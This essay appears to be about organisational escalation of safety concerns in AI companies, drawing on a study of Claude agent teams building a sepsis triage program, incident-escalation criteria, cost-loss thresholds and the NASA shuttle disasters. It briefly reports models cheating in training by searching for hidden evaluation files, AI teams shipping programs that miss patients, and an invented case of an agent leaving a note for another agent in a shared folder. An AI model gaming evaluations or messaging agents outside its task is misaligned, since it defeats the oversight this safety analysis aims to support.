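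Some of her doubts are about the smoke-room experiment. There was no fire, so the students who stayed put were correct, and people on their own may be too jumpy. She also lists many situations in which people freeze although nothing dangerous is happening, such as when they could correct a professor's equation in front of a class. That suggests a general reluctance to stand out more than a particular fear of looking afraid. If she is right, a role holder would help by making it ordinary to speak up about anything odd. Her doubt about whether groups really underreact is harder to settle, because experimenters can't use real fires. An AI company would have to decide how many harmless reports its people are willing to read in order to catch a serious one.

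### A safety lead in teams of AI agents

The most detailed recent test of naming someone used AI agents instead of people. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave software tasks to single agents and to teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose.

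Teams made choices that were worse for patients. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and small for the other two models. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. They were also less likely to fix the problem when they did discover it. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams, although the researchers caution that this breakdown doesn't prove causation.

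The researchers then changed how the teams worked. In one version, the project manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out what the finished system had to do to be safe. The second task was to build a news recommender, which scored better on safety if it recommended less misinformation. The table gives the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

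| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | 26 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15 | 5 |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 8.5 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4 |
| Single agent, no team | 24 | 12 |

A safety lead brought the average team level with a single agent on the sepsis task, but the lead alone made no detectable difference on the recommender. Even on the sepsis task, the effect varied widely between models, from 79 points for Mythos Preview to nothing for Claude Opus 4.1.

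Telling every coder that safety was their personal responsibility didn't close the gap on the sepsis task. Neither did requiring coders to escalate any safety concern to the project manager, who would decide what to do. That requirement is quite close to a plain escalation rule, whereas the safety lead could inspect the whole program and repair it. The study is therefore better evidence for giving someone the job of looking for problems, with some power to act, than for a rule about passing concerns upward. In a separate task, where teams wrote consulting proposals, the researchers added an ethics lead who sat outside the normal chain of delegation and had authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, this raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's.

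It isn't clear how much of this applies to engineers. The agents had no careers to protect and, as far as anyone knows, no fear of looking foolish, so they risked almost nothing by speaking up. They mostly kept to the task the manager had given them, which Srinivasan and colleagues consider sensible behaviour in itself. Safety problems can evidently go unreported when they fall outside everyone's assigned work, even if nobody is afraid to mention them, and engineers with narrow assignments probably have the same weakness. The study can't show whether a human lead would use the authority when it threatened a colleague's deadline. The lead in the study also had a numerical target for safety, which someone trying to understand an odd log doesn't have. All the models came from one company.

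### "That's your job"

Naming one person could give everyone else an excuse to stop paying attention. The volunteer's dilemma supports this objection, because once one person is certain to report, the others do best by doing nothing, and naming someone creates that equilibrium.

If the other witnesses stopped reporting problems once a role holder was named, that would be harmless if the role holder saw everything. In the example with ten witnesses, somebody reports the problem 83% of the time without any role. If the company names one of them as role holder and the other nine stop reporting, the role holder has to catch 83% of problems alone to match that rate.

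There isn't much evidence on whether colleagues do less once one person is named. Moriarty compared people who had agreed to watch the belongings with people who hadn't, so the study doesn't show what neighbours do when they overhear someone else agree. In the sepsis task, the other seven coders may have left safety to the lead, but the team still did much better than ordinary teams. On the news recommender, if the other coders did less, that might have cancelled out the lead's work. Or there may have been less to react to, since agents in ordinary teams discovered harm in about 7% of runs on that task, compared with 27% on the sepsis task.

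The best answer to the objection is probably to give everyone else a small duty. An office worker who smells smoke has to raise the alarm even if the floor has a fire warden. In an AI team, everyone else's duty would be to tell the role holder about anything odd. An engineer asked to write the report could fairly reply that this is the role holder's job, but that would not excuse never mentioning the problem.

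The role holder can also ask each team member every week what they have seen. Answering a direct question takes less courage than volunteering a worry, and an engineer who has a worry but doesn't mention it when asked is deliberately withholding it. Engineers also need a way to take a concern further if the role holder dismisses it. In the smoke room, most students stayed seated because two strangers carried on with their questionnaires, and a colleague whose job is to judge concerns would probably influence people more than those strangers did.

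## Deciding which concerns to escalate

A role holder has to decide whether to escalate a concern before anyone knows what it means. In the invented case of the model that left a note in a shared folder, the observation matched a written trigger, which settled the question. Many observations won't match a trigger so clearly, and then the role holder has to judge how likely it is that something is wrong.

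It helps to make this decision in a fixed order. The role holder first writes down what the agent did and what it was allowed to do in the test, because a recipient can't assess a description like "the model behaved oddly". If the behaviour matches a trigger, they escalate even if they think it is harmless. If it doesn't, they still look through earlier reports for the same behaviour, estimate the chance of a real problem, and escalate if that chance exceeds a threshold the company chose in advance.

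### Fixed triggers and what they miss

Fixed triggers are quick to apply and should lead role holders in different teams to the same answer. However, they cover only the problems that someone thought of in advance.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies eight written criteria to ten documented AI incidents. The criteria were designed for escalation between countries, but the lessons apply fairly well to a single company. The criteria classed five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" (worth sharing information about) and three as "discard". They worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code.

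One of the discarded cases concerned a user whose violent conversations OpenAI's internal systems had flagged. OpenAI allegedly didn't alert the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. The case failed the first criterion, that AI helped to cause the harm, because AI had only offered a way to detect the danger, but a person using judgement would be unlikely to discard it.

Existing laws have similar gaps. Gomez and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. On their reading of SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer can detect the theft but usually can't see what the thief does with the weights. Gomez and colleagues recommend a short list of events that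 people must escalate at once, regardless of the harm so far. They base this on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox to it. An agent gaining access to a network it was meant to be cut off from would belong on an AI company's list.

Triggers also miss problems that look minor individually. European rules require banks to add together computer failures that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues' criteria do the same for AI incidents. At OpenAI, a rule to link all reports about the package store would have connected the late May sighting to the June 27 alert.

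A trigger should also be worded so that an engineer can check whether it has been met. The EU's phrase "serious harm to a person's health" has no measurable threshold. SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, are clear but leave out a breach that does moderate harm to 10,000 people. For a team testing agents, "any message to an agent outside the same task" is a better trigger than "concerning behaviour" because an engineer can look for it in a log.

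### How judgement drifts

Judgement can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but it changes with experience. A role holder who has looked into 30 strange messages and found nothing wrong will look less hard at the next one, which will usually be harmless too. No single decision seems careless, yet after a year the team may tolerate things that would have alarmed it at the start.

Counting incidents is one way to limit the drift. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when there is an abnormal change in how often something happens, how severe it is or how widely it spreads. Banks already do this with fraud, expecting some losses and escalating when they exceed a set tolerance. The approach would suit cheating by models in training, which is too common to escalate every case. OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, became more frequent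 during one training run before the Hugging Face incident. A trigger based on the rate might have caught this without anyone having to judge a particular case serious. But OpenAI worked out the rates only afterwards, and such a trigger requires someone to track them during training.

The baseline can drift as well. If a team compares each month only with the month before, a slow rise never looks abnormal, so it should keep comparing with a fixed starting period. Gomez and colleagues also warn that too few AI incidents have been recorded to set reliable baselines across the industry. A single company's logs of minor misbehaviour may be large enough to set a baseline.

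### Microsoft's sensitive uses test

Microsoft has used a fixed trigger for AI products since 2019. It reviews a project as a "sensitive use" if foreseeable use or misuse of the system meets any of three criteria. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives the current wording:

| Criterion | Microsoft's example |
|---|---|
| "A consequential impact on an individual's legal status or life opportunities" | Systems that prioritise access to healthcare |
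| "Significant physical or psychological injury" | Safety alert systems in industrial workplaces |
| Could "restrict, infringe upon, or undermine the ability to realize an individual's human rights" | Computer vision in public spaces that could restrict the right to assemble |

Microsoft's training unit *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* lists an earlier version of the criteria: "denial of consequential services", "risk of harm" and "infringement on human rights". The current first criterion is wider because it also covers consequential impacts short of denial, such as a system moving a patient down a waiting list.

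Meeting a criterion sends a project to review but doesn't decide the result. In the training unit's example, a law enforcement agency wanted facial recognition to check drivers at traffic stops, book people into prison and verify prisoners as they moved around inside it. An employee submitted all three uses, and a working group of experts decided each one separately. The group rejected the use at traffic stops because the technology wasn't mature enough to manage the consequences of mistakes. It supported a trial system for the two prison uses, with safeguards. The employee only had to recognise that the request involved one of the categories, which is much easier than deciding whether police should have the system.

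Employees have submitted more than 1,900 cases since 2019, including over 450 in the year to June 2026. According to Microsoft, more than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or similarly autonomous systems.

The three criteria are about people a product might affect. An agent that leaves a note for another agent during a test hasn't injured anyone or restricted their rights, so an engineer who applied the criteria literally wouldn't escalate it. Microsoft seems to read them more broadly. It reviewed Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, as a sensitive use because of its agentic capabilities, which none of the criteria mention. In 2025 it also started an Emerging Technologies programme for risks that formal policy may not cover yet. A company with fixed triggers needs a similar place to send concerns that don't meet them.

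### How likely a problem has to be

When no trigger applies, the role holder can borrow a rule from weather forecasting, where people have to decide whether to pay for protection against a storm that may not come. Let C be the cost of escalating, L the loss that escalating would prevent, and p the probability that the problem is real. Escalating costs C whether or not there is a problem. Staying silent costs nothing if there isn't one and L if there is, which averages p × L. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

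p × L > C, or p > C/L

If escalating leads to a pause costing $200,000 and a missed problem costs $20 million, the threshold for escalating is a 1% chance that the problem is real (200,000 divided by 20,000,000). A role holder who is 95% sure that a note is harmless should still escalate it, because staying silent costs $1 million on average, five times as much as the pause.

The example assumes that a pause prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the loss avoided falls to $10 million and the threshold rises to 2%. The example also assumes that every escalation leads to a pause. If the recipient just spends an hour looking at the report, at a cost of perhaps $200, the threshold for sending it falls to one in 100,000. The role holder should then pass on almost anything they can't explain, and leave the 1% test to whoever decides whether to pause.

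Nobody can measure p for behaviour they have seen only once, and L is a guess too. The formula is still useful because it shows how sure someone has to be that nothing is wrong before deciding not to escalate. Even if L were a tenth as large, the threshold would be 10%, and people who say "it's probably nothing" often have more doubt than that.

### Why most escalations will be false alarms

Suppose a team finds 1,000 oddities, 10 of which are real problems, and the role holder escalates 90% of the real problems and 5% of the rest.

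| | Real | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| Not escalated | 1 | 940.5 | 941.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Someone who judges 95% of the harmless cases correctly still escalates about 58 oddities, of which only about 15% are real problems. There are 99 harmless cases for every real one, so even a 5% error rate produces many false alarms.

Escalating those 58 and leaving the others alone is still right, because 15% of the 58 are real, far above the 1% threshold, compared with only about 0.1% of the others. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, calculates a warning system's total cost as C for every warning, true or false, plus L for every miss. The total here is $31.7 million, made up of $11.7 million for the pauses and $20 million for the missed problem. Ignoring all 1,000 oddities would cost $200 million, and so would pausing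 for every one. A role holder who never made a mistake would spend $2 million, so the imperfect one achieves 85% of the possible saving.

The two blanket policies perform equally well because the share of real problems happens to equal the threshold. A given level of skill also achieves the largest share of the possible saving at this point. If only one oddity in 1,000 were a real problem, about 1.8% of escalations would involve real problems, and the pauses would barely be worthwhile. At one in 10,000, that share would fall to about 0.2%, and the role holder would need better evidence before anyone paused a test.

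These are averages, and luck matters a lot when real problems are rare. If the role holder has an independent 10% chance of missing each of the ten real problems, they have a 35% chance of missing none and a 26% chance of missing two or more, which would cost at least $40 million. In 2025, Stephenson, who studies forecasts of severe events, derived formulas for both the mean and variance of the total loss. A company that couldn't absorb a bad year has a reason to set its threshold below C/L.

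### When people stop responding

All of this assumes that someone acts on every escalation. If 85% of escalations are false alarms, the chance that ten in a row are all false alarms is about 20%. A recipient who has just read ten false alarms will probably give the next report less attention, although it is as likely to be real as the first.

Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add this to the weather model with a compliance rate q, the probability that people act on a warning. The expected cost once someone has given a warning becomes

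q × C + (1 − q) × p × L

If recipients act on every escalation in the example, each one costs $200,000. If they act on only half, the average cost rises to about $1.6 million, because each ignored escalation leaves a 15% chance of losing $20 million. The total cost across all 1,000 oddities rises from $31.7 million to about $116 million.

Suppose a stricter role holder escalates 80% of the real problems and 1% of the harmless oddities. That makes about 18 escalations, 45% of them real. If recipients act on every one, the total is $43.6 million. The strict role holder misses one more problem, but this is much better than sending 58 reports to people who ignore half of them. The role holder who sends 58 does better only if recipients act on more than about 93% of them. The numbers are invented, and how quickly engineers lose patience is an empirical question, but the example shows that a response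 rate that sounds respectable can be too low.

### Tiers and cheap first checks

A company can also protect people's attention by sorting reports by severity, as OpenAI plans to do, rather than asking the role holder to hold any back. The most serious might prompt a phone call, others might be sent as a message that needs an answer by the next day, and the rest might go into a log that anyone can search. The log takes almost no work to keep, and role holders can compare new reports with the earlier cases in it.

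Sorting concerns requires judging severity early, and numerical scales can make this harder. Two of the incidents in the test by Gomez and colleagues were sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok and psychological harm among chatbot users. Each scored 3 in several categories of harm but never reached the 4 required for escalation, although regulators clearly treated the harm as severe. The assessors still marked both "escalate" after grouping the individual cases together, so they seem to have overridden their own scale. A role holder should likewise be able to move a report up a tier without proving that it belongs there.

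The other way is to do a check that takes little effort before pausing anything. At Microsoft, a champion looks through past sensitive uses for guidance on a similar case, and takes the new case to the experts if there is no similar one or if it needs more expertise. For its wider reviews of generative AI products, Microsoft has employees answer a few factual questions, and software then selects the requirements that apply.

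Suppose a check in the example costs $2,000 and clears nine out of ten false alarms. The 58 escalations would lead to about 14 pauses, 65% of them for real problems, and the company would save about $8.8 million. But if the check also cleared one of the nine real problems, the company would lose almost $20 million. The check is worthwhile only if it wrongly clears fewer than about one real problem in 20. OpenAI's responders did such a check on June 27, when they traced the scanning to a hacking test and let it continue. Relying on past cases is also risky, because responders may use one wrong dismissal to justify another.

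### An owner and a trigger for each uncovered risk

A company also has to work out where it needs triggers. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) argues that teams working with AI agents face risks that have no owner, because companies usually assign responsibility by software component. It proposes giving each of these risks an owner, a trigger and an authority to contain the damage.

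| Risk | Owner | Trigger | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool does something its description doesn't cover | Owner of the tool's specification | Its observed effects differ from its declared ones | Disable the tool or fix its version |
| An agent's steps are each allowed but cause harm together | Owner of the agent or workflow | The record of actions shows an effect outside the agent's scope | Stop the run and quarantine the workflow |
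| Another team's software treats a model's uncertain output as fact | One owner whom both teams name | The output becomes more variable or changes form | Coordinate a rollback and correct what the other team has already done |
| A model starts to behave differently | Model owner | Drift or a fall in quality | Return to an earlier version after assessing the effects on others |
| A supplier, prompt or tool changes without notice | Owner for unannounced changes | A monitor detects the change | Freeze the system |

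Most of these triggers concern what an agent did, whereas ordinary alerts detect errors. In the shared-folder example, the test finished normally, so an error alert would have missed the note. A trigger for effects outside the agent's scope could have caught it if someone had written that scope down. Iyer's owners can stop things themselves, so they are closer to risk owners than to role holders, but a role holder could use the table to find out whom to tell.

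Iyer derived the proposal from a model and didn't observe any teams. The model specifies who owns what, what the team monitors and who can act for an ordinary software team, a team that adds some AI to its product, and a team built around agents. Iyer then scored the teams from 0 to 2 on detecting, containing and escalating various failures, and counted a failure as uncovered if its total was 2 or less. In one scenario, a team's updated AI model gives the same answers on average but varies more, which makes another team's software fail occasionally. Detection scores 0 because no alarm goes off in either team. Containment scores 1 because the first team can restore the old model once someone finds the cause. Escalation scores 0 because nobody is responsible for problems between the teams. The total is 1, so the failure counts as uncovered.

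In the main comparison, the agent team had five uncovered failures out of 15 and the other two teams had none. But the ordinary software team faced only four scenarios and the mixed team nine, because Iyer left out failures that their systems couldn't have. When Iyer applied every scenario to every team, the ordinary software team had the most uncovered failures.

The result also depends on the assumption that agent teams have no named owner for the first three risks in the table. Adding those owners to the model closes all five gaps, so the benefit of naming owners is nearly built into the model, as Iyer more or less acknowledges. To support the assumption, the paper cites public failures such as Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy. A tribunal held the airline liable. The case shows that the company disputed responsibility for its chatbot, but not whether anyone inside the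 airline was in charge of it.

Iyer reports no trial with a real team, but three senior engineering managers reviewed the scenarios, the team descriptions and the main findings. They gave 94 ratings in total, and 90 of these meant that the manager recognised the item. This is evidence that the problems are familiar, but it doesn't show that the proposed owners and triggers would catch them. Two of the managers said they wanted the receiving team's software to allow for uncertain outputs, but "do not see it happening".

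## Who receives a concern and who can stop the work

Once a role holder escalates a concern, the result depends on who receives it and what power they have. NASA's handling of the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003 is one of the best-documented cases of concerns being escalated without effect. Engineers were worried, and safety staff attended the meetings. NASA later told investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that this claim "did not reflect reality".

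### Three requests for a photograph

About 82 seconds after launch on January 16, a large piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing. Analysts reviewing the launch film noticed the strike the next morning. It was larger than any they had seen before, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. They wanted outside help photographing the shuttle in orbit.

Three requests followed. The head of the film analysts made the first to a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center. A contractor's manager, acting for worried employees, made the second in a call to another manager in Houston. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team of engineers assessing the damage, emailed the third to his own engineering department: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

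On January 22, the manager at Kennedy asked the Defense Department to start planning for pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the group in charge of the mission, heard about this and asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for them. None did, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes. Ham hadn't asked Rocha's team, which was the team analysing the strike.

Rocha's team learned that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need", a term most of them couldn't define when investigators asked. They had to show that the damage was bad to get the pictures they needed to assess it. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but didn't send it because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. Columbia broke up on re-entry on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

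Pictures might not have saved the crew. NASA later studied a repair in orbit, which it rated high risk, and a rescue by a second shuttle. But the crew could have stayed in orbit until about February 15, so there was time to try something.

### From observation to decision

An AI company can set out the route for a concern before anyone needs it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies document safety objections formally, answer them in writing, and escalate them independently of managers under pressure to deliver. In practice this requires a written record, a first assessment, a named recipient, a deadline, a decision with reasons, a reply to whoever raised the concern, and a second route in case the recipient is the problem, and something went wrong at each step during Columbia's flight.

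In the case of the engineer who found a model's note in a shared folder, the role holder writes down what the log shows, what the test allowed and what nobody knows yet, and attaches the log. Details tend to get lost as such a record is passed up. The engineers assessing Columbia's wing briefed a mission manager for 40 minutes. He passed their findings on to Ham's group in about three minutes, without the slides, and the official minutes of that meeting left out the foam strike. One of the slides mentioned only at the bottom that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the engineers' test data. The original record should therefore accompany every summary, and the summary should start with the uncertainties.

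The first assessment mostly settles how urgent the concern is. It can go wrong if a confident person has the wrong expertise. Shuttle managers repeatedly consulted a specialist in heat-resistant tiles, who told them any damage could be handled in maintenance after landing. But the foam might have hit the carbon panels on the edge of the wing, and he wasn't an expert on those. A network engineer could make the same mistake about messages between AI agents. It is safer to let the person making the first assessment decide how fast a concern moves, but not close one that meets a trigger.

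The named recipient should be someone who can change what happens to the run, with a deputy for nights and holidays. NASA had an official channel to Ham's group, but Rocha's team sent its request through its own department, largely because nobody from the official channel had been taking part in the team's work. Managers therefore treated the request as something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered this lack of connection the most compelling reason for the poor communication. An AI company could publish one contact for each team and require anyone else who receives a concern to forward it to that contact.

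A deadline for answering a concern needs a consequence if it is missed. On the first Sunday of the flight, Rocha emailed to ask whether anyone was arranging for the astronauts to inspect the wing, and he never got an answer. At an AI company, a missed deadline could send the concern to the next person up or pause the work, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule does for severe alerts. The right deadline depends on how quickly harm could spread. An hour may be too long for an agent that has reached the internet, while a week is probably fine for an odd pattern in finished runs.

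The recipient then decides whether to continue, change or pause the work, and writes down why. Without written reasons, people can easily dismiss a warning by redefining it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank that revealed how vulnerable the bank's bonds were to rising interest rates. The risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, which set off the run that destroyed it. Writing down the reason for the change might not have prevented this, but it would have allowed someone else to dispute that reason.

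The reply should go to the engineer as well as the role holder. Rocha's team thought the cancellation was a final refusal of its own request, but managers had partly been reacting to the request from Kennedy. A reply that identified the request, the decision and the person to contact would have exposed the misunderstanding. Replying this way would also give people a reason to report the next problem.

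A second route for raising a concern matters most when the person who receives it has an interest in the answer. Ham was also due to help manage the next launch, which NASA would have had to delay if it found that foam was a serious danger. Going around a manager looks disloyal, so people should be able to use the second route without accusing anyone. For example, a role holder who disagrees with an answer could tick a box that sends a copy to an executive outside the project. The law also requires some large developers to maintain internal reporting channels.

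### Four levels of power

If the role holder still thinks the answer they get is wrong, what they can do depends on their power. They may only be able to advise, or they may be able to require a written answer or pause the work for a limited time. They may also have a veto, which stops the work until they agree to let it continue.

As in the rule for escalating, dividing the cost of each power by the loss it would prevent shows roughly how sure someone should be before using it. A missed problem again costs $20 million.

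| Power | Cost of using it | Chance of a real problem needed |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | $200 for an hour's reading | 0.001% |
| Require a written answer | $2,000 for a day or two of work | 0.01% |
| Pause for up to a day | $200,000 | 1% |
| Veto a release | $10 million in lost business | 50% |

The costs are invented, and the calculation assumes that each power would prevent the whole loss, which overstates the value of advice because a manager can ignore it. Even so, one strange log may well justify believing there is a 1% chance of a serious problem, but rarely a 50% chance. A veto therefore needs much better evidence than a role holder usually has.

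Advice requires little and doesn't threaten anyone, so managers may speak more openly to an adviser than to someone who can halt their project. But they can also ignore advice without leaving any trace, and an adviser may take the blame for an outcome they couldn't control. Kroll and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility for the failure of a larger system. Their example is the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a woman in 2018. Prosecutors charged the driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the woman. A company would be doing something similar if it named a role holder, gave them no power and then asked after an incident why they hadn't prevented it.

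Requiring a written answer makes a concern harder to ignore, and managers may think more carefully about reasons recorded under their name. But the work continues while everyone waits for the answer, and a busy manager can paste in the same paragraph each time. Kroll and colleagues warn that documentation can become an "expensive but meaningless" ritual. A good record also doesn't guarantee a good decision. NASA lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986 even though engineers had documented their growing concern about the seals in its booster rockets. It also lost Columbia, where investigators found no similar record of concern about foam.

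A temporary pause gives people time to investigate before more harm is done. It suits training runs fairly well, because engineers can usually restart a run from a saved copy of the model. A live test with many agents may be harder to resume. The pause should expire unless someone with more authority extends it, or it becomes a veto. But a manager who dislikes the pause can then wait for it to end. The team could prevent this by requiring the manager to answer the concern before restarting.

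Of the four powers, only a veto can withstand pressure from a determined manager. In 2002, a task force suggested that a shuttle launch require "three keys", held by NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety office. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board didn't think this was a perfect solution, but it wanted an independent body with the authority to halt launch preparations or intervene during a flight.

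The case against giving a role holder a veto is mostly practical. An engineer who does the job part-time would face heavy pressure the first time they blocked a release, and the company might replace them with someone more agreeable. Managers might also assume a project is safe because the role holder didn't veto it. The veto should probably go to a body with its own technical staff, while the role holder has the right to a written answer and, for runs that could do damage quickly, a short pause.

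### Making a halt ordinary

Stopping work can be an ordinary part of the day, as it is on Toyota's assembly lines. A worker who sees a defect pulls a cord, which turns on a light and calls a team leader. The car keeps moving while they look at the problem. If the problem isn't solved by the time the car reaches the end of the worker's station, that section of the line stops, whether or not the leader has come. The worker doesn't have to be certain or win an argument, and a pull may take only a minute of the leader's attention.

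Many construction and oil companies give workers, often including contractors, stop-work authority. Anyone who believes a job is dangerous can halt it. A supervisor then examines the hazard, and the crew starts again once they have dealt with it. This takes more courage than pulling the cord because the work stops before any discussion, and the worker is interrupting colleagues over something that might turn out to be harmless.

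People with the power to stop work don't always use it. At NASA, investigators found that employees seldom used the shuttle's hazard reporting system and that managers sometimes disregarded safety "time outs". During Columbia's flight, some engineers worried that damage near the landing gear could leave the shuttle with a burst tyre, a possible threat to the seven people aboard. NASA's leaders believed that any of these engineers could have stopped an operation, but the engineers ran landing simulations after hours, apparently because they were reluctant to raise the matter through official channels.

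Managers may worry more that people will halt work too often. Suppose a company has 40 role holders, each of whom pauses a run once every three months. At $200,000 a pause, this would cost $32 million a year, and to break even the pauses would have to prevent an average of 1.6 losses a year of $20 million each. Toyota's team leaders have a minute or so to look at a concern before work stops. If a research lead had half an hour and could settle nine out of ten concerns, the cost would fall to $3.2 million. But the lead would have to settle them correctly, and OpenAI's responders settled the June 27 alert too easily. The lead should therefore have to explain any unauthorised behaviour, not just identify the test it came from.

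### Inside the team or outside it

Whether people use these powers also depends on whom they work for. A role holder inside the team sees the logs, knows which unusual results are new, and hears colleagues' informal remarks. But the team's manager usually wants the test finished and may also decide the role holder's pay. Someone outside the team can be blunter, but often hears about a problem only after the team has explained it away.

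At NASA's Johnson Space Center, a single official represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety, and was expected to give an independent assessment of their own activities before each launch. Shuttle managers also paid for safety support out of the programme's budget, so the people checking their work depended on them for funding. Safety staff attended the engineers' meetings about Columbia's wing and the mission managers' meetings, but said little. One contractor asked a safety representative whether the analysis was adequate, was told that it was, and did not pursue the matter.

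NASA's most senior safety official was further from the programme and should have been freer to object. When he heard about a possible request for pictures, he deferred to the shuttle's managers. The safety organisation depended on the programme for resources and couldn't do detailed analysis, so he had little basis for challenging their opinion.

Earlier safety reforms changed NASA's organisation chart but left the funding much as it was. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress required separate safety offices, but their funding remained tied to the programmes they oversaw. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority across the agency, but NASA created the office without that authority. Government auditors questioned the funding again in 1990, and NASA still hadn't centralised safety funding by 2003, according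 to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

A formally separate body can also lose its independence gradually. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing employees, acting on behalf of the US aviation regulator, did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX. When the regulator's own engineers raised concerns, its managers overruled them. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

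Independence seems to work better when the outside reviewers can do the technical work. The Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force, has about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, and isn't subject to the launch schedule or budget. At the time of the Columbia investigation, about 2.9% of the launches it had checked had failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the rockets or how much their customers spent, but the arrangement shows that outside reviewers can know enough to be useful.

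An AI company could divide the role holder's reporting lines. The role holder would work in the team and take ordinary instructions from its manager, but a safety group outside the project would appoint them, receive their escalations and judge how well they did the role. The group would need its own engineers and budget, or it would defer to the project. The role holder would still see the logs as an insider and would have some protection. But if they wanted a promotion in the team, they would still have a reason to please its manager. Colleagues might also tell them less if they seemed to work for somebody else.

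### When a warning sign becomes normal

Even independent role holders and their managers can get used to a problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger accident, called this the normalisation of deviance. A practice that breaks a safety standard comes to seem normal because people repeat it and nothing terrible happens. This happens across an organisation, much as one role holder's judgement drifts after 30 harmless messages.

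The shuttle's designers had not planned for foam to hit it, but foam did so on flight after flight. Because the shuttles came back safely, NASA came to treat the damage as a routine maintenance issue. In October 2002, a large piece struck one of the booster rockets. Managers ordered an analysis but set the deadline after the next launch. During Columbia's flight, Ham called the argument for allowing that launch "lousy", although she had attended the review that accepted it and hadn't questioned it.

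Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers face the same conditions. They compete to release models quickly, and each release that goes well makes the next one easier to approve. Divisions between teams keep information from people who could act on it, and the companies largely check themselves. According to the paper, new rules alone won't fix this, because an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure. A company could likewise have an escalation role holder in every team and answer every concern on time, yet gradually accept worse behaviour from its models.

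The paper is better at explaining how such a drift might happen than at showing that it has. It examines Challenger, the 737 MAX and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, all famous failures, so it can't show how often organisations with the same pressures avoid disaster. Barkett and colleagues accept this, writing that "consistency is not proof". A company that revises its safety policy might be lowering its standards or learning from experience. To tell these apart, they suggest checking whether revisions tend to follow new safety findings or competitors' releases, which seems a sensible test, but they haven't carried it out. They also concede that AI developers are more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage.

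The proposal for written objections and written answers takes little enough effort to be worth adopting on this evidence, but it wouldn't have been enough to prevent the Challenger disaster. The night before the launch, engineers argued against it in an emergency teleconference because the cold might stop the seals from working. Managers heard the objection and overruled it. Earlier, people who wanted to launch had to prove that it was safe, but by then people who wanted a delay had to prove that launching was unsafe.

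Barkett and colleagues therefore want each stage of a model's release to require positive evidence of safety, and want the authority to halt kept separate from the authority to ship. The same principle could apply when a role holder pauses work, so that the manager has to show why it can safely continue. Requiring proof that a new model is safe in every respect could stop AI research altogether, since nobody can provide it. The requirement is more workable if the manager has to answer a specific question. After the note in the shared folder, for example, the team might have to show that agents can no longer write to the folder before restarting the test.

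### Agreeing in advance what a warning will do

Kroll and colleagues draw on many of the same disasters but are more sceptical of organisational fixes. They warn against treating a safety culture "like an operating system to be installed". People's habits, incentives and relationships determine whether a new procedure has any effect, and adding the procedure doesn't change them. An escalation role is the sort of thing a company might add and then count as a solution.

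Experiments on teams support some of this scepticism. Kroll and colleagues report that appointing a devil's advocate has limited effects when the dissent isn't sincere or the rest of the group treats it as a formality. A critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Rocha had the information but little influence, while NASA's head of safety had a senior position but no analysis of his own. The route for passing concerns between them didn't work, so neither could make up for what the other lacked.

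Permission to speak isn't enough if managers can reopen the whole argument each time. Kroll and colleagues think an organisation needs to have agreed beforehand to treat a certain kind of concern as decisive. A junior pilot can override a senior one in an emergency only if the airline has already accepted that this will sometimes cause a needless delay.

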